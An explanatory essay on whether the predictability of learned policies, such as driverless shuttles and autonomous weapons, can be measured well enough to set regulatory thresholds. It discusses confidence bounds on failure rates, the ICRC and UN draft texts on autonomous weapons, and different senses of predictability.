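# Can the predictability of a learned policy be measured well enough to regulate on it?

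## Learned policies and what a regulatory threshold must specify

A learned policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and it is produced by training rather than written by hand. In a driverless car, the observations are camera images and other sensor readings, and the actions are steering, braking and accelerating. A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software. Its observation is the text so far, including whatever its tools have returned, and its action is the next piece of text or the next command to a tool.

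Some proposed rules would prohibit or restrict such systems on the ground that nobody can predict their behaviour. To enforce such a rule, a regulator needs a property it can measure and a threshold, the value of that property at which the rule permits or forbids the system. States are drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), from a group of governmental experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention, would prohibit the use of these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft that contains the same ban and also requires predictability. The December 2025 text contains no number for how well anyone must be able to anticipate the effects, and the Red Cross paper mentions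 none in the July draft.

### Where a policy's behaviour comes from

The simplest way to train a policy is to have it copy people. In behaviour cloning, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes it, developers collect pairs of observations and actions from demonstrators, and training adjusts the weights of a neural network until it gives high probability to the actions the demonstrators took. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function must therefore capture every aspect of the desired behaviour, according to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). This is difficult because safety requirements for learned systems rarely exist as one complete formal document. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds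 them scattered across regulations, engineering requirements, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations.

A policy's actions also change what its sensors pick up next, and the policy must then act on that. Suppose a policy that learned from human drivers lets a vehicle drift twenty centimetres towards the kerb. The drivers seldom drifted, so the training data hold few examples of how to recover, and the policy's next action is likely to be worse than the last. Roboticists call this compounding errors. A standard remedy, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) sets out, is to let the policy run, ask an expert for the right action in the states it reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. This makes the states in the training data more like those the policy meets in service. But demonstrators make mistakes too, and *An Introduction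 to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even a perfect copy of flawed demonstrations can perform badly once it runs on its own.

Because of the loop, a regulator cannot rely on replaying recorded human driving and counting how often the policy picks the same action as the human. In a replay, the policy's choices never alter the next image, so its errors cannot build up. *Physical AI* warns that a low error rate on demonstrations does not guarantee success in the loop. The test has to run the vehicle, or a simulator that responds to the policy's actions. Language-model agents can also fail as a loop even when each output looks plausible. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give examples of agents that rely on stale memory, skip a validation step or retry without limit.

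An inspector can come close to checking conventional aircraft software by reading it instead of running it. Under DO-178C, the standard for avionics software, engineers link each requirement to particular code and each piece of code back to a requirement, so an inspector can compare the two. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this method fails for a neural network because the behaviour comes from the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also gives the reason that a network may return different outputs for the same input. This is less convincing, because developers can make a trained network deterministic by always taking its highest-scoring action, as in the policies studied in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026). Even a deterministic network, however, contains no line that an inspector could read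 and match to a requirement such as "give way to pedestrians".

Hand-written software needs testing, but testing alone has never been enough. Engineers can learn a lot about a steel beam from a few load tests, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Software lacks this continuity, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) stresses, so passing a set of tests is weak evidence about inputs that nobody tried. The report calls on developers to supplement testing with analysis, meaning reasoning that connects the code to the claimed property. Much of that analysis cannot be done for a learned policy, so the evidence has to come more from running the system and counting what happens, and a regulator needs some statistics to use those counts.

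### A shuttle with 10,000 clean hours

In a hypothetical case, a town wants a shuttle driven entirely by a learned policy between its railway station and its hospital. Before asking for a permit, the maker froze the policy's weights and ran the shuttle for 10,000 hours at an average of 15 kilometres an hour, without a failure. A failure is an outcome that is unacceptable under a stated rule, in this case a collision with a person, a vehicle or a fixed object.

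The town wants to know the shuttle's failure rate, which is the probability of failure per unit of exposure (here, per hour of driving) under stated conditions of use. Those conditions are the situations the shuttle meets in service and how often each occurs, which engineers call the "operational profile". Nobody can observe the failure rate directly, so the maker has to estimate it. The obvious estimate, failures divided by hours, is zero, but the true rate is almost certainly higher. A second test of the same shuttle might produce one or two collisions, which would change the estimate.

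Rolling a die shows how far a clean record can mislead. The chance of a six is one in six on every roll, yet ten rolls in a row will contain no six about 16% of the time. In general, if each of *n* independent trials has probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Treating each hour of driving as one trial gives these figures for the shuttle:

| If the true rate is one failure per | the chance of 10,000 clean hours is about |
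|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% |
| 2,200 hours | 1% |
| 3,300 hours | 5% |
| 4,300 hours | 10% |
| 10,000 hours | 37% |
| 100,000 hours | 90% |

A shuttle that collides once every 1,000 hours would almost never produce the maker's record, so the test effectively rules it out. But one that collides once every 10,000 hours would produce the record more than a third of the time, and the test cannot distinguish it from a shuttle ten times safer.

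A confidence bound turns this into a single figure. The tester picks a small probability, say 5%, and finds the failure rate at which a record this good would turn up only 5% of the time. For the shuttle, that rate is about one failure per 3,300 hours, called the 95% upper confidence bound. The 95% is the confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if testers repeated it many times. It does not mean that this particular shuttle has a 95% chance of being better than one failure per 3,300 hours. That claim would also require an estimate, made before any testing, of how safe such shuttles tend to be. Lowering the bound to the very low rates that regulators often want takes far more hours than most makers can drive.

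The arithmetic assumes that the hours are independent and equally risky, and real driving can violate both conditions. If low winter sun confuses the policy, its failures will cluster on bright December afternoons. Pan and colleagues found clustering when they analysed 479 disengagements, events in which a test car leaves autonomous mode, from four companies' public-road testing in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would have, and Pony AI's about three times as much. When disengagements were treated as independent, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but the trend was not distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the extra variation. Disengagements are not crashes, and the data are old, but the same problem applies to the shuttle. If its failures cluster, the simple formula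 can give a tighter bound than the evidence warrants.

### The parts of a threshold

Suppose the town writes this rule: *in passenger service on the station–hospital route, at the hours and in the weather in which the town will run it, the shuttle may collide with a person, a vehicle or a fixed object no more than once per 4,000 hours of driving, and the maker must show this at 95% confidence before the town issues a permit.* This limit is lax, since it allows about one collision in every two years of a full-time driver's work. The shuttle still fails, because its collision-free record shows, at 95% confidence, only that it collides no more than once per 3,300 hours.

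The town's rule has six parts: the property measured, the unit of exposure, the conditions of use, the numerical threshold, the confidence level and the party who must prove compliance. If any one is missing, the test can't give a result. Engineers have long asked for most of these parts. The National Research Council wanted every claim of dependability to state a property, a degree and an environment. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

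Without a stated property, the rule might require only that the shuttle be "predictable". The maker could then cite its collision record, while a critic could reply that passengers never know when the shuttle will brake, and both would have a real property in mind. A shuttle that hit the same bollard every morning would be highly predictable but unfit for service. The property must also concern what happens in the world, not only what the software registers. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in heavy wind and aquaplaned for nine seconds before its reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway, and one pilot died. As the National Research Council recounts, the software fully met its specification, which was to block reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were under compression. It should have blocked reverse thrust only in the air. The town would make the same mistake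 if it measured how reliably the shuttle brakes when its detector reports a pedestrian, because the measurement would leave out any pedestrian the detector missed.

The rule must specify the unit of exposure, because a maker could otherwise choose one that favours its vehicles. If the rule allowed one collision per 4,000 hours without specifying hours of driving, the maker could include time spent charging. Counting by distance instead of time changes how vehicles rank. If the maker's vehicle averages 15 kilometres an hour and a rival with the same collisions per hour averages 30, the rival has half as many collisions per kilometre. A count without exposure is not a rate, and it can also change the ranking. Pan and colleagues show that, in the California data, cumulative disengagements would put the companies in a different order from disengagements per mile. For language-model agents they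 suggest task-hours or tool calls as the unit, though incident reports about agents seldom record either.

The conditions of use matter most to what the number means. If the 10,000 hours were all in dry summer daylight, the figure would not apply to the icy mornings when the hospital needs the shuttle. How often each situation arises matters as much as which situations arise. The National Research Council gives the example of a protection system at an industrial plant that may fail once in a thousand demands, on the assumption that it will be needed at most ten times a year. That works out to one failure a century. If it is needed a hundred times a year instead, the same equipment fails once a decade, even though nothing is wrong with it. A new school on the shuttle's route could likewise make failures more frequent than the town allowed for when it set the threshold, with no change to the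 shuttle.

The conditions include the version of the policy. The National Research Council treats a modified system as a new one, because a local change can alter the behaviour of parts that nobody touched. Retraining is seldom local, since it can shift every weight in the network. If the maker retrains the policy after the test to make the shuttle's braking smoother, the 10,000 hours were recorded with the earlier version, and someone has to justify again whatever they are taken to show about the new one.

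Unless the rule sets a numerical limit, the town cannot decide whether a bound of one failure per 3,300 hours is good enough. The rule also needs separate limits for failures of different severity. In the National Research Council's illustration, a railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million, because the first causes delay and the second may kill. A single limit for the shuttle would either be far too strict for needless emergency stops or permit far too many injuries to pedestrians.

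If the rule doesn't specify a confidence level, whoever does the calculation can determine the result. The maker can report an estimated collision rate of zero and pass any threshold. An opponent can insist on 99.99% confidence, at which the same record shows only that the rate is no higher than one collision per 1,100 hours. The same shuttle, with the same 10,000 hours, passes the town's rule at 90% confidence and fails at 95%. No finite test gives 100% confidence, so the town has to choose a level based on how often it is willing to license a shuttle that does not meet the limit.

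A threshold must also specify who bears the burden of proof. The town's rule puts it on the maker, so the upper bound on the collision rate must be below the limit, and a short test counts against the maker. If the town instead had to prove the shuttle too dangerous, it would need enough collisions to show that the rate is above the limit. A shuttle with ten hours of testing and no collisions would then get its permit, even though that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision every three or four hours. The National Research Council places the burden on developers, reasoning that nobody should treat a system as dependable while its dependability is unknown.

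That duty leaves the evidence with the maker, which has the most to gain from it. The maker's log is what *Auditability Is Not One Property* calls a trace, a record of states, actions and what followed. An auditor can verify the record by re-executing its steps, but cannot establish that the maker kept it honestly. A maker could drop forty bad hours and submit a log in which every remaining hour passes the audit. A town that relies on the maker's test therefore needs its own recorder on the shuttle, or its own inspector aboard for a share of the hours that the maker does not choose.

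## The proposals to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons

The most explicit proposal to prohibit machines because people cannot predict them comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and has helped develop many of its rules. The proposal concerns autonomous weapons, which the ICRC defines as weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention once a person has activated them. The weapon's sensors compare what they detect with a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of warship, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The definition does not require AI, so it covers landmines as well as drones in which a learned policy picks the target.

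### What the ICRC would prohibit

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all the others.

In 2024 the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* put the proposal into treaty language. Under that wording, a human user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, including what will trigger it to apply force. The user must also be able to predict and limit its effects in those circumstances. If either condition fails, states may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer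 or use the weapon.

A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. A soldier who lays a pressure mine on an unfenced path can explain how it works but can't predict who will step on it. A learned policy might have the opposite problem. It might strike only tanks in thousands of desert trials, while no one could explain how it told a tank from a lorry. The ICRC's wording would prohibit both weapons, and would prohibit the learned policy even if the policy's effects were better known than those of the weapon it replaced.

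The closest thing to a threshold in the proposal is the ICRC's statement that users must be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". This could refer to how often the weapon does what the user expects, or to how strong the evidence for that expectation is. Suppose that tests of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, show with 99.9% confidence that it picks a wrong target in no more than one strike in 100. Suppose also that a new naval gun has made no errors in 30 trials, which shows, at 95% confidence, only that its error rate is below about one in ten. Going only by the words "reasonable degree of certainty", a reviewer could reject the munition because it may err too often, reject the gun because the evidence is thin even though it may be nearly perfect, or approve either one.

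The ICRC says that weapons that incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, are likely to have unpredictable effects. It includes machine learning for two reasons. The software may be so opaque that neither the official who reviews the weapon nor the soldier who uses it can understand its output, and a system that keeps learning after activation may start to apply force in ways its user did not foresee. Developers can prevent continued learning by freezing the weights, as the shuttle's maker did, so the case for banning a weapon with a frozen policy rests on opacity.

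In the body of its latest position paper, the ICRC argues that opacity makes a weapon "indiscriminate by nature", but in the executive summary it says only that opacity "potentially" does so, which leaves it unclear how strong a claim it is making. The law of war already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. If the stronger claim is right, opaque weapons are already illegal and a treaty would only confirm it, but if only the weaker claim is right, someone has to examine each weapon to determine whether it is prohibited.

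### From the law of war to a ban

The ICRC set out its full argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (October 2025) and reissued it with editorial changes as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (December 2025). The argument starts from the premise that the law of war requires users to anticipate the effects of their weapons. An attacker must direct each attack at a specific military objective and be able to limit its effects. The rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. People must make these judgements before the attack. With an autonomous weapon, the last chance is at activation, so the commander must assess every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

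Few states dispute that premise, but they can still disagree about how good the forecast must be. In its strictest wording, the ICRC asks users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. Taken literally, that would rule out every weapon with any chance of error. Elsewhere the ICRC treats risk as a matter of degree. It considers a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine less likely to hit a merchant ship, and sees a high risk that a weapon sent after soldiers' utility trucks will strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. It also writes that a user should be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. An army could apply only this second standard, under which compliance depends on how likely a wrong strike is.

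The next premise is that some systems prevent their users from anticipating effects. The ICRC treats a failure to explain a weapon's output as equivalent to a failure to predict it, but a gunner who cannot explain how a fuse works can still anticipate what it will do from its test record. The ICRC still has a good reason for wanting users to understand the mechanism, because that helps them judge when the test record no longer applies. A commander who knows that a bomb steers by GPS can foresee that jamming will throw it off course, and one who knows that it follows a laser can foresee problems with smoke. Nobody can read such limits from the weights of a neural network, so testers have to find them by trying smoke, jamming, darkness and decoys, and an enemy will look for conditions they didn't test.

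The ICRC concludes from these premises that using such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing". The comparison fits one of the ICRC's own examples, in which a commander activates a weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it. It fits much less well if the commander has relevant test results showing one wrong target in 1,000 strikes. Most learned weapons would fall between these two cases, where the analogy does not help a reviewer decide.

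### Swarms and probability distributions

A swarm is a group of drones or other machines that coordinate among themselves. Their interactions can produce behaviour that no machine would show alone. The ICRC argues that the performance of complex swarms "cannot be absolutely known" and that forecasts must instead use probability distributions tied to expected environmental inputs. It finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects from such forecasts, and concludes that these weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

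As it stands, this step is too broad. If probabilistic knowledge were never enough, unguided artillery would be unlawful everywhere, because armies also describe its accuracy with probability distributions. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, and a hospital stands 120 metres from the target. The commander can tell from the distribution that some shells would probably hit the hospital, and can hold fire.

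A better argument is that a distribution of swarm behaviour measured on a test range may not hold in battle. A shell's scatter depends mostly on things an army can measure, such as wind, barrel wear and the propellant charge. A swarm's behaviour may depend on the terrain, the number of machines flying and an enemy trying to mislead them. The ICRC argues similarly that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons in general less reliable in war than in peacetime.

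The munitions in a swarm can also fail together. Suppose a commander launches 100 munitions, each with a 1% chance of striking a wrong target. If their errors are independent, there will be no wrong strikes about 37% of the time, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. But if all 100 run the same policy and err only when glare off a wet road causes all of them to err, there will be no wrong strikes 99% of the time and 100 the other 1%. The average is one wrong strike per 100 munitions in both cases, so a commander who knows only the error rate of a single munition cannot tell whether the swarm is likely to make a few scattered errors or, rarely, to strike wrong targets with every munition.

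Both problems are about evidence, and an army could address them for a particular swarm by testing the whole swarm at full size and against people trying to fool it. It could also restrict how it uses the swarm. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an earlier technical report, says that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree because their environment triggers them, but that limits on the task, the environment, the time and the area can make the consequences more predictable. For example, the consequences of using the same swarm would be much easier to predict for ten minutes over open sea than for a day over a city.

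The ICRC also objects that nobody can reduce some judgements about targets to formulae or numerical values. For example, a soldier bending down with a rifle may be surrendering or preparing to fire. This objection is harder to answer with tests, because measuring an error rate requires someone to label each trial strike right or wrong. That is easy enough when the target is a warship, but if lawyers cannot agree on which strikes were errors, testers cannot calculate the rate. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from most such cases by banning those that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A measured threshold is far more plausible for weapons restricted in that way.

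### The wording in Geneva

States have negotiated over this language in the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. An earlier draft asked states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The December 2025 draft no longer contained those words, and in January Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for their return.

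In their place, the GGE on LAWS draft asked states to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft also included a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Together, these provisions shifted the focus from the weapon to the plan for using it. A commander can meet this standard with an erratic weapon by confining it to an empty stretch of sea. Under the ICRC's proposal, the same weapon could still be illegal because its user could not explain how it functions.

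The older terms came back in the July 2026 draft. In its August paper, the ICRC supported in particular paragraph 32, which contained the ban, and paragraph 39(c), which required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It did not ask states to add its own definition of an unpredictable weapon. The two new provisions it proposed would have banned autonomous weapons that target people and limited other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

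The terms were still in dispute when the group met for its final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the sessions, records an argument over the removal of the word "adequately" from the text. Singapore wanted that word or "sufficiently" restored, and noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability the text required. Australia said that the terms had separate technical meanings, and that what mattered was whether a system was predictable enough to inform human judgement. The United Kingdom pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine thought the requirement was common sense, since any responsible user would want a predictable weapon. Nobody in these exchanges proposed a number, although an existing treaty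 on mines contains numerical limits on failure.

On 3 September the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a new draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that he had kept the disputed terms because they mattered to many states, and had added text to clarify what each required. He also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons, because some states objected to the treaty-like word "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The ICRC's proposal covers development and production as well as use, so the deletion moved the draft further from that proposal.

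The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. In it, the chair describes measures based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His summary does not mention predictability or show which disputed terms remained after the last night of talks. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

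The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The group's own recommendations were more cautious. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript, the group recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of any instrument, and decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

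### The case against new rules

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the existing law of war applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from war, but offered no figures. The argument still matters because the ICRC's test is absolute, so it could prohibit a learned weapon that hit fewer civilians than the artillery an army would otherwise use. A comparative test would avoid that result, but it would need reliable error rates for both weapons.

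Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating for the record how it interprets the text. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate says that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty. Under this interpretation, paragraph 32 would at most restate each state's existing obligations, and the negotiations would not have changed the meaning of "anticipated".

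The ICRC accepts that careful application of existing law should already produce many of the limits it proposes, but it wants a treaty because states disagree about what that law requires of autonomous weapons. It cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a case where states acted before armies had fielded the weapon. But that ban covers lasers designed specifically to blind, which an inspector can check by examining the design. Unpredictability depends on the user and the place as well as the weapon, so a treaty that banned unpredictable weapons without defining the term would carry much of the present disagreement into the new rules.

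### Legal review and testing

Officials who review new weapons would probably be the first to apply a treaty, whatever its wording. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that a reviewer can do this only if the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable, and that a state must repeat the review when a modification changes the weapon's function or effects. Retraining a learned policy could easily count as such a modification. The December draft would require a new review after changes with a "significant impact" on targeting or effects, and the United Kingdom argued for the word "material" because reviewers know it better. With either word, a reviewer would still not know how much a policy's behaviour must change before earlier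 test results are no longer valid.

Türkiye and the United States are not parties to the protocol. Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside it have effective reviews, while some parties have no review procedure.

US policy is more specific about testing than the UN drafts. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic operational testing. The weapon must function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Changes made after operational testing require further testing, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Systems must be robust enough to minimise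 the probability and consequences of failure, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so officials decide when the probability is low enough.

### What a tester would still need to know

Each of the weapons texts supplies some of the six parts of the town's rule for the shuttle:

| Part of a threshold | ICRC proposal | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
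| Property | User can understand, predict and explain functioning, and predict and limit effects | User can anticipate and limit effects | Weapon functions as anticipated, within the intended time and area |
| Unit of exposure | None | None | None |
| Conditions of use | Normal or expected circumstances | Circumstances of use | Realistic operations against an adaptive enemy |
| Numerical threshold | None ("reasonable degree of certainty") | None ("adequately") | None ("minimize") |
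| Confidence level | None | None | None |
| Who must prove compliance | User and state reviewer | State | Military developer, to senior officials |

Without a specified unit of exposure, the choice of unit alone could change a test's result. The ICRC regards each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so a tester might count errors per strike or per activation. If a weapon chooses a wrong target once in 1,000 strikes, and each activation leads to 20 strikes, then about one activation in 50 will include a wrong target. The weapon would meet a limit of one error in 500 if the tester counted errors per strike, but exceed it if the tester counted them per activation.

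The conditions of use are also incomplete, because none of the texts requires anyone to state how often each situation will arise. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine pressed for realistic simulations during the final week in Geneva, and Mexico accepted an ICRC suggestion that tests should be representative. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only when necessary. Even a simulation that is realistic in every detail can give the wrong failure rate if, for example, a civilian bus appears in one run in 1,000 but on one road in ten.

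In all three texts, the state that wants the weapon also judges the evidence for it. The December draft encourages states to exchange their review practices, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye added on 4 September that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data. A state could therefore declare a weapon predictable without showing any test results to another government.

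## What "predictable" can mean

A government has to decide which kind of predictability to test for, even if it publishes all its test results. An engineer may call a weapon predictable because it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. A commander may mean that it seldom fails, and a lawyer may mean that its effects stay within known limits. A weapon can have any one of these properties without the others.

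*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three meanings of "predictability". Technical predictability is the extent to which a system performs as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate its individual actions. Predictability of outcomes is the extent to which they can anticipate the effects of using it. In Holland Michel's example, a drone maps a network of tunnels on its own. It may perform as well as it did in testing, but its operators can't predict which way it will turn because they don't know where the tunnels go. They may still be able to predict that using it will produce a map and harm nobody.

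Proposed rules often mention determinism, explainability and reliability in the same breath as predictability. Each of them can be present when predictability is absent.

### Determinism and explainability

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. After an accident, investigators can therefore feed a recorded input back into the system and reproduce its output. Determinism helps a forecaster only if the forecaster knows the input in advance, and in some systems a tiny error in measuring the input soon ruins the forecast. Suppose a drone with a deterministic policy flies fast through a wood, and any error in an estimate of its position doubles every second. Someone who knows its position to within a millimetre can forecast it to within about a metre ten seconds ahead, but only to within 33 metres after 15 seconds. Measuring the position a thousand times more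 precisely would extend the forecast by only ten seconds, so nobody could predict where the drone will be in a minute, even though its policy contains no randomness.

Explaining why a system did something is different from knowing beforehand what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, uses the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. On this view, the most important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, and an explanation comes too late to save the delivery.

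In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and that training can teach them this without teaching them why. He compares advanced AI systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to anticipate behaviour that they cannot fully explain. In his view, explanations mostly help the engineers who design a system or trace its faults, and they can mislead everyone else. He cites two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, meant to show which parts of the picture an image classifier had relied on as evidence for a given label. The map for "Siberian husky" was remarkably similar to the map for "transverse flute".

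Explanations can still help users judge when a test record no longer applies, because a system may be right for the wrong reasons. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may produce acceptable answers in every test and later apply the same logic to reach a disastrous one. For example, a policy that recognised tanks by the sand around them would pass every desert trial and could fail in snow. An explanation could expose this flaw, but the commander would still need a forecast of what the policy will do.

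### Frequencies and failures

Suppose an airport installs a gate that selects passengers for a search by simulating a fair coin toss. Nobody can predict whether it will select the next passenger, as the airport intends. But out of 10,000 passengers, it will select between 4,902 and 5,098 about 95% of the time. A rule that required individual actions to be predictable would forbid the gate, but a rule that required only long-run frequencies to be predictable would allow it.

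More data would not improve a forecast of the gate's next choice. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecaster would call heads on every toss and be wrong 30% of the time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of information and shrinks as the forecaster learns more. If a shuttle brakes hard on one trip in 50 and nobody knows why, a regulator would want to know which kind of uncertainty this is. If the cause is reflections from one shop window, the maker can forecast the braking and probably prevent it.

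A system that always fails is perfectly predictable. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability, which is the extent to which a system avoids failure. Under the formal definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a system that always gives the worst possible result has zero unpredictability, just like one that always gives the best. A system that always fails is occasionally useful. A mine detector that is always wrong is as good as a perfect one once its operator knows to reverse its answers.

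A reliable system can still be unpredictable, because a low failure rate doesn't indicate what the failures will be like. Suppose two robot arms in a warehouse each mishandle one parcel in 100,000. One always drops the parcel when it fails, so the warehouse can fence off the floor beneath it. The other has failed once by crushing a parcel, once by throwing one and once by reaching behind itself, and its next failure may be different again. In a later report for UNIDIR, Holland Michel described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Any complex machine will inevitably fail, but if an autonomous system's failures are also unforeseeable, engineers cannot write a complete list of failures to guard against.

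Testers can still measure the second arm's failure rate, as long as the rule defines failure by its effects. If failure means "any contact with a person above a stated force", they can count kinds of failure that nobody had imagined. If the rule instead lists dropping, crushing and throwing, they may have to record a failure that isn't on the list as a success.

### Effects in the world

The ICRC's earlier technical report distinguishes two senses of predictability. The narrow sense is knowing how a weapon functions, and the broad sense is knowing what will result from using it. A landmine that always detonates under a certain weight is highly predictable in the narrow sense but highly unpredictable in the broad sense.

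Improving the mine's trigger would not help, because the soldier who lays the mine would still not know who will walk down the path. He could not learn this from casualty rates either. A health ministry with good hospital records might forecast next year's casualties in a mined district quite accurately, but the forecast would not help the soldier avoid killing a farmer.

A strong chess program is the opposite case, since its result is easy to predict even though its individual moves are hard to guess. A beginner who could foresee each move could play as well as the program does. Yet the beginner can predict with great confidence that the program will win. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that the beginner knows the program will not reach out and upset the board.

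These two forecasts rest on different grounds. The beginner expects the program to win because it is good at chess and its aim is to win, so the forecast would fail if the program had a bug or a different aim. The board is safe however the program plays, because the program has no arm. A regulator can use the same distinction for a language-model agent. A company might trust an agent not to delete its customer records because the agent has never done so in testing. If the agent's account can only read the records, the company can instead rely on the access controls, which are conventional software that an inspector can read.

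### Who forecasts, and how far ahead

Predictability also depends on the forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the error that remains when the best forecaster in a given class predicts a given distance into the future on a given budget. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Cars C and D depend on both, and for cars E and F no simple formula gives good forecasts.

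A dispatcher who knows the route but not the weather could forecast car A's results but could only guess at car B's. With a weather report, the dispatcher could forecast the results of A, B, C and D. Being able to forecast results matters even though the six cars perform equally well on average, because the dispatcher can avoid most of car A's failures by keeping it off winding roads. The dispatcher would not know which of car F's trips to cancel.

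Different people could forecast different things about the town's shuttle as it approaches a crossing:

| Forecaster | Information | Distance ahead | Possible forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The policy's weights and the exact sensor data | A fraction of a second | The next action, found by running a copy of the policy |
| Operator | The route, the weather and the timetable | An hour | Whether the shuttle will finish its trip |
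| Statistical model | Records of thousands of trips | A month | The number of emergency stops |
| Pedestrian | The shuttle's position and speed | A second or two | Whether it is going to stop |

The designer's forecast is the most exact, but it covers the shortest time ahead because the designer must wait for the sensor data. The pedestrian is most at risk and has the least information. If a rule required only that the shuttle be "predictable", the maker could satisfy it with the designer's forecast, which would not help pedestrians.

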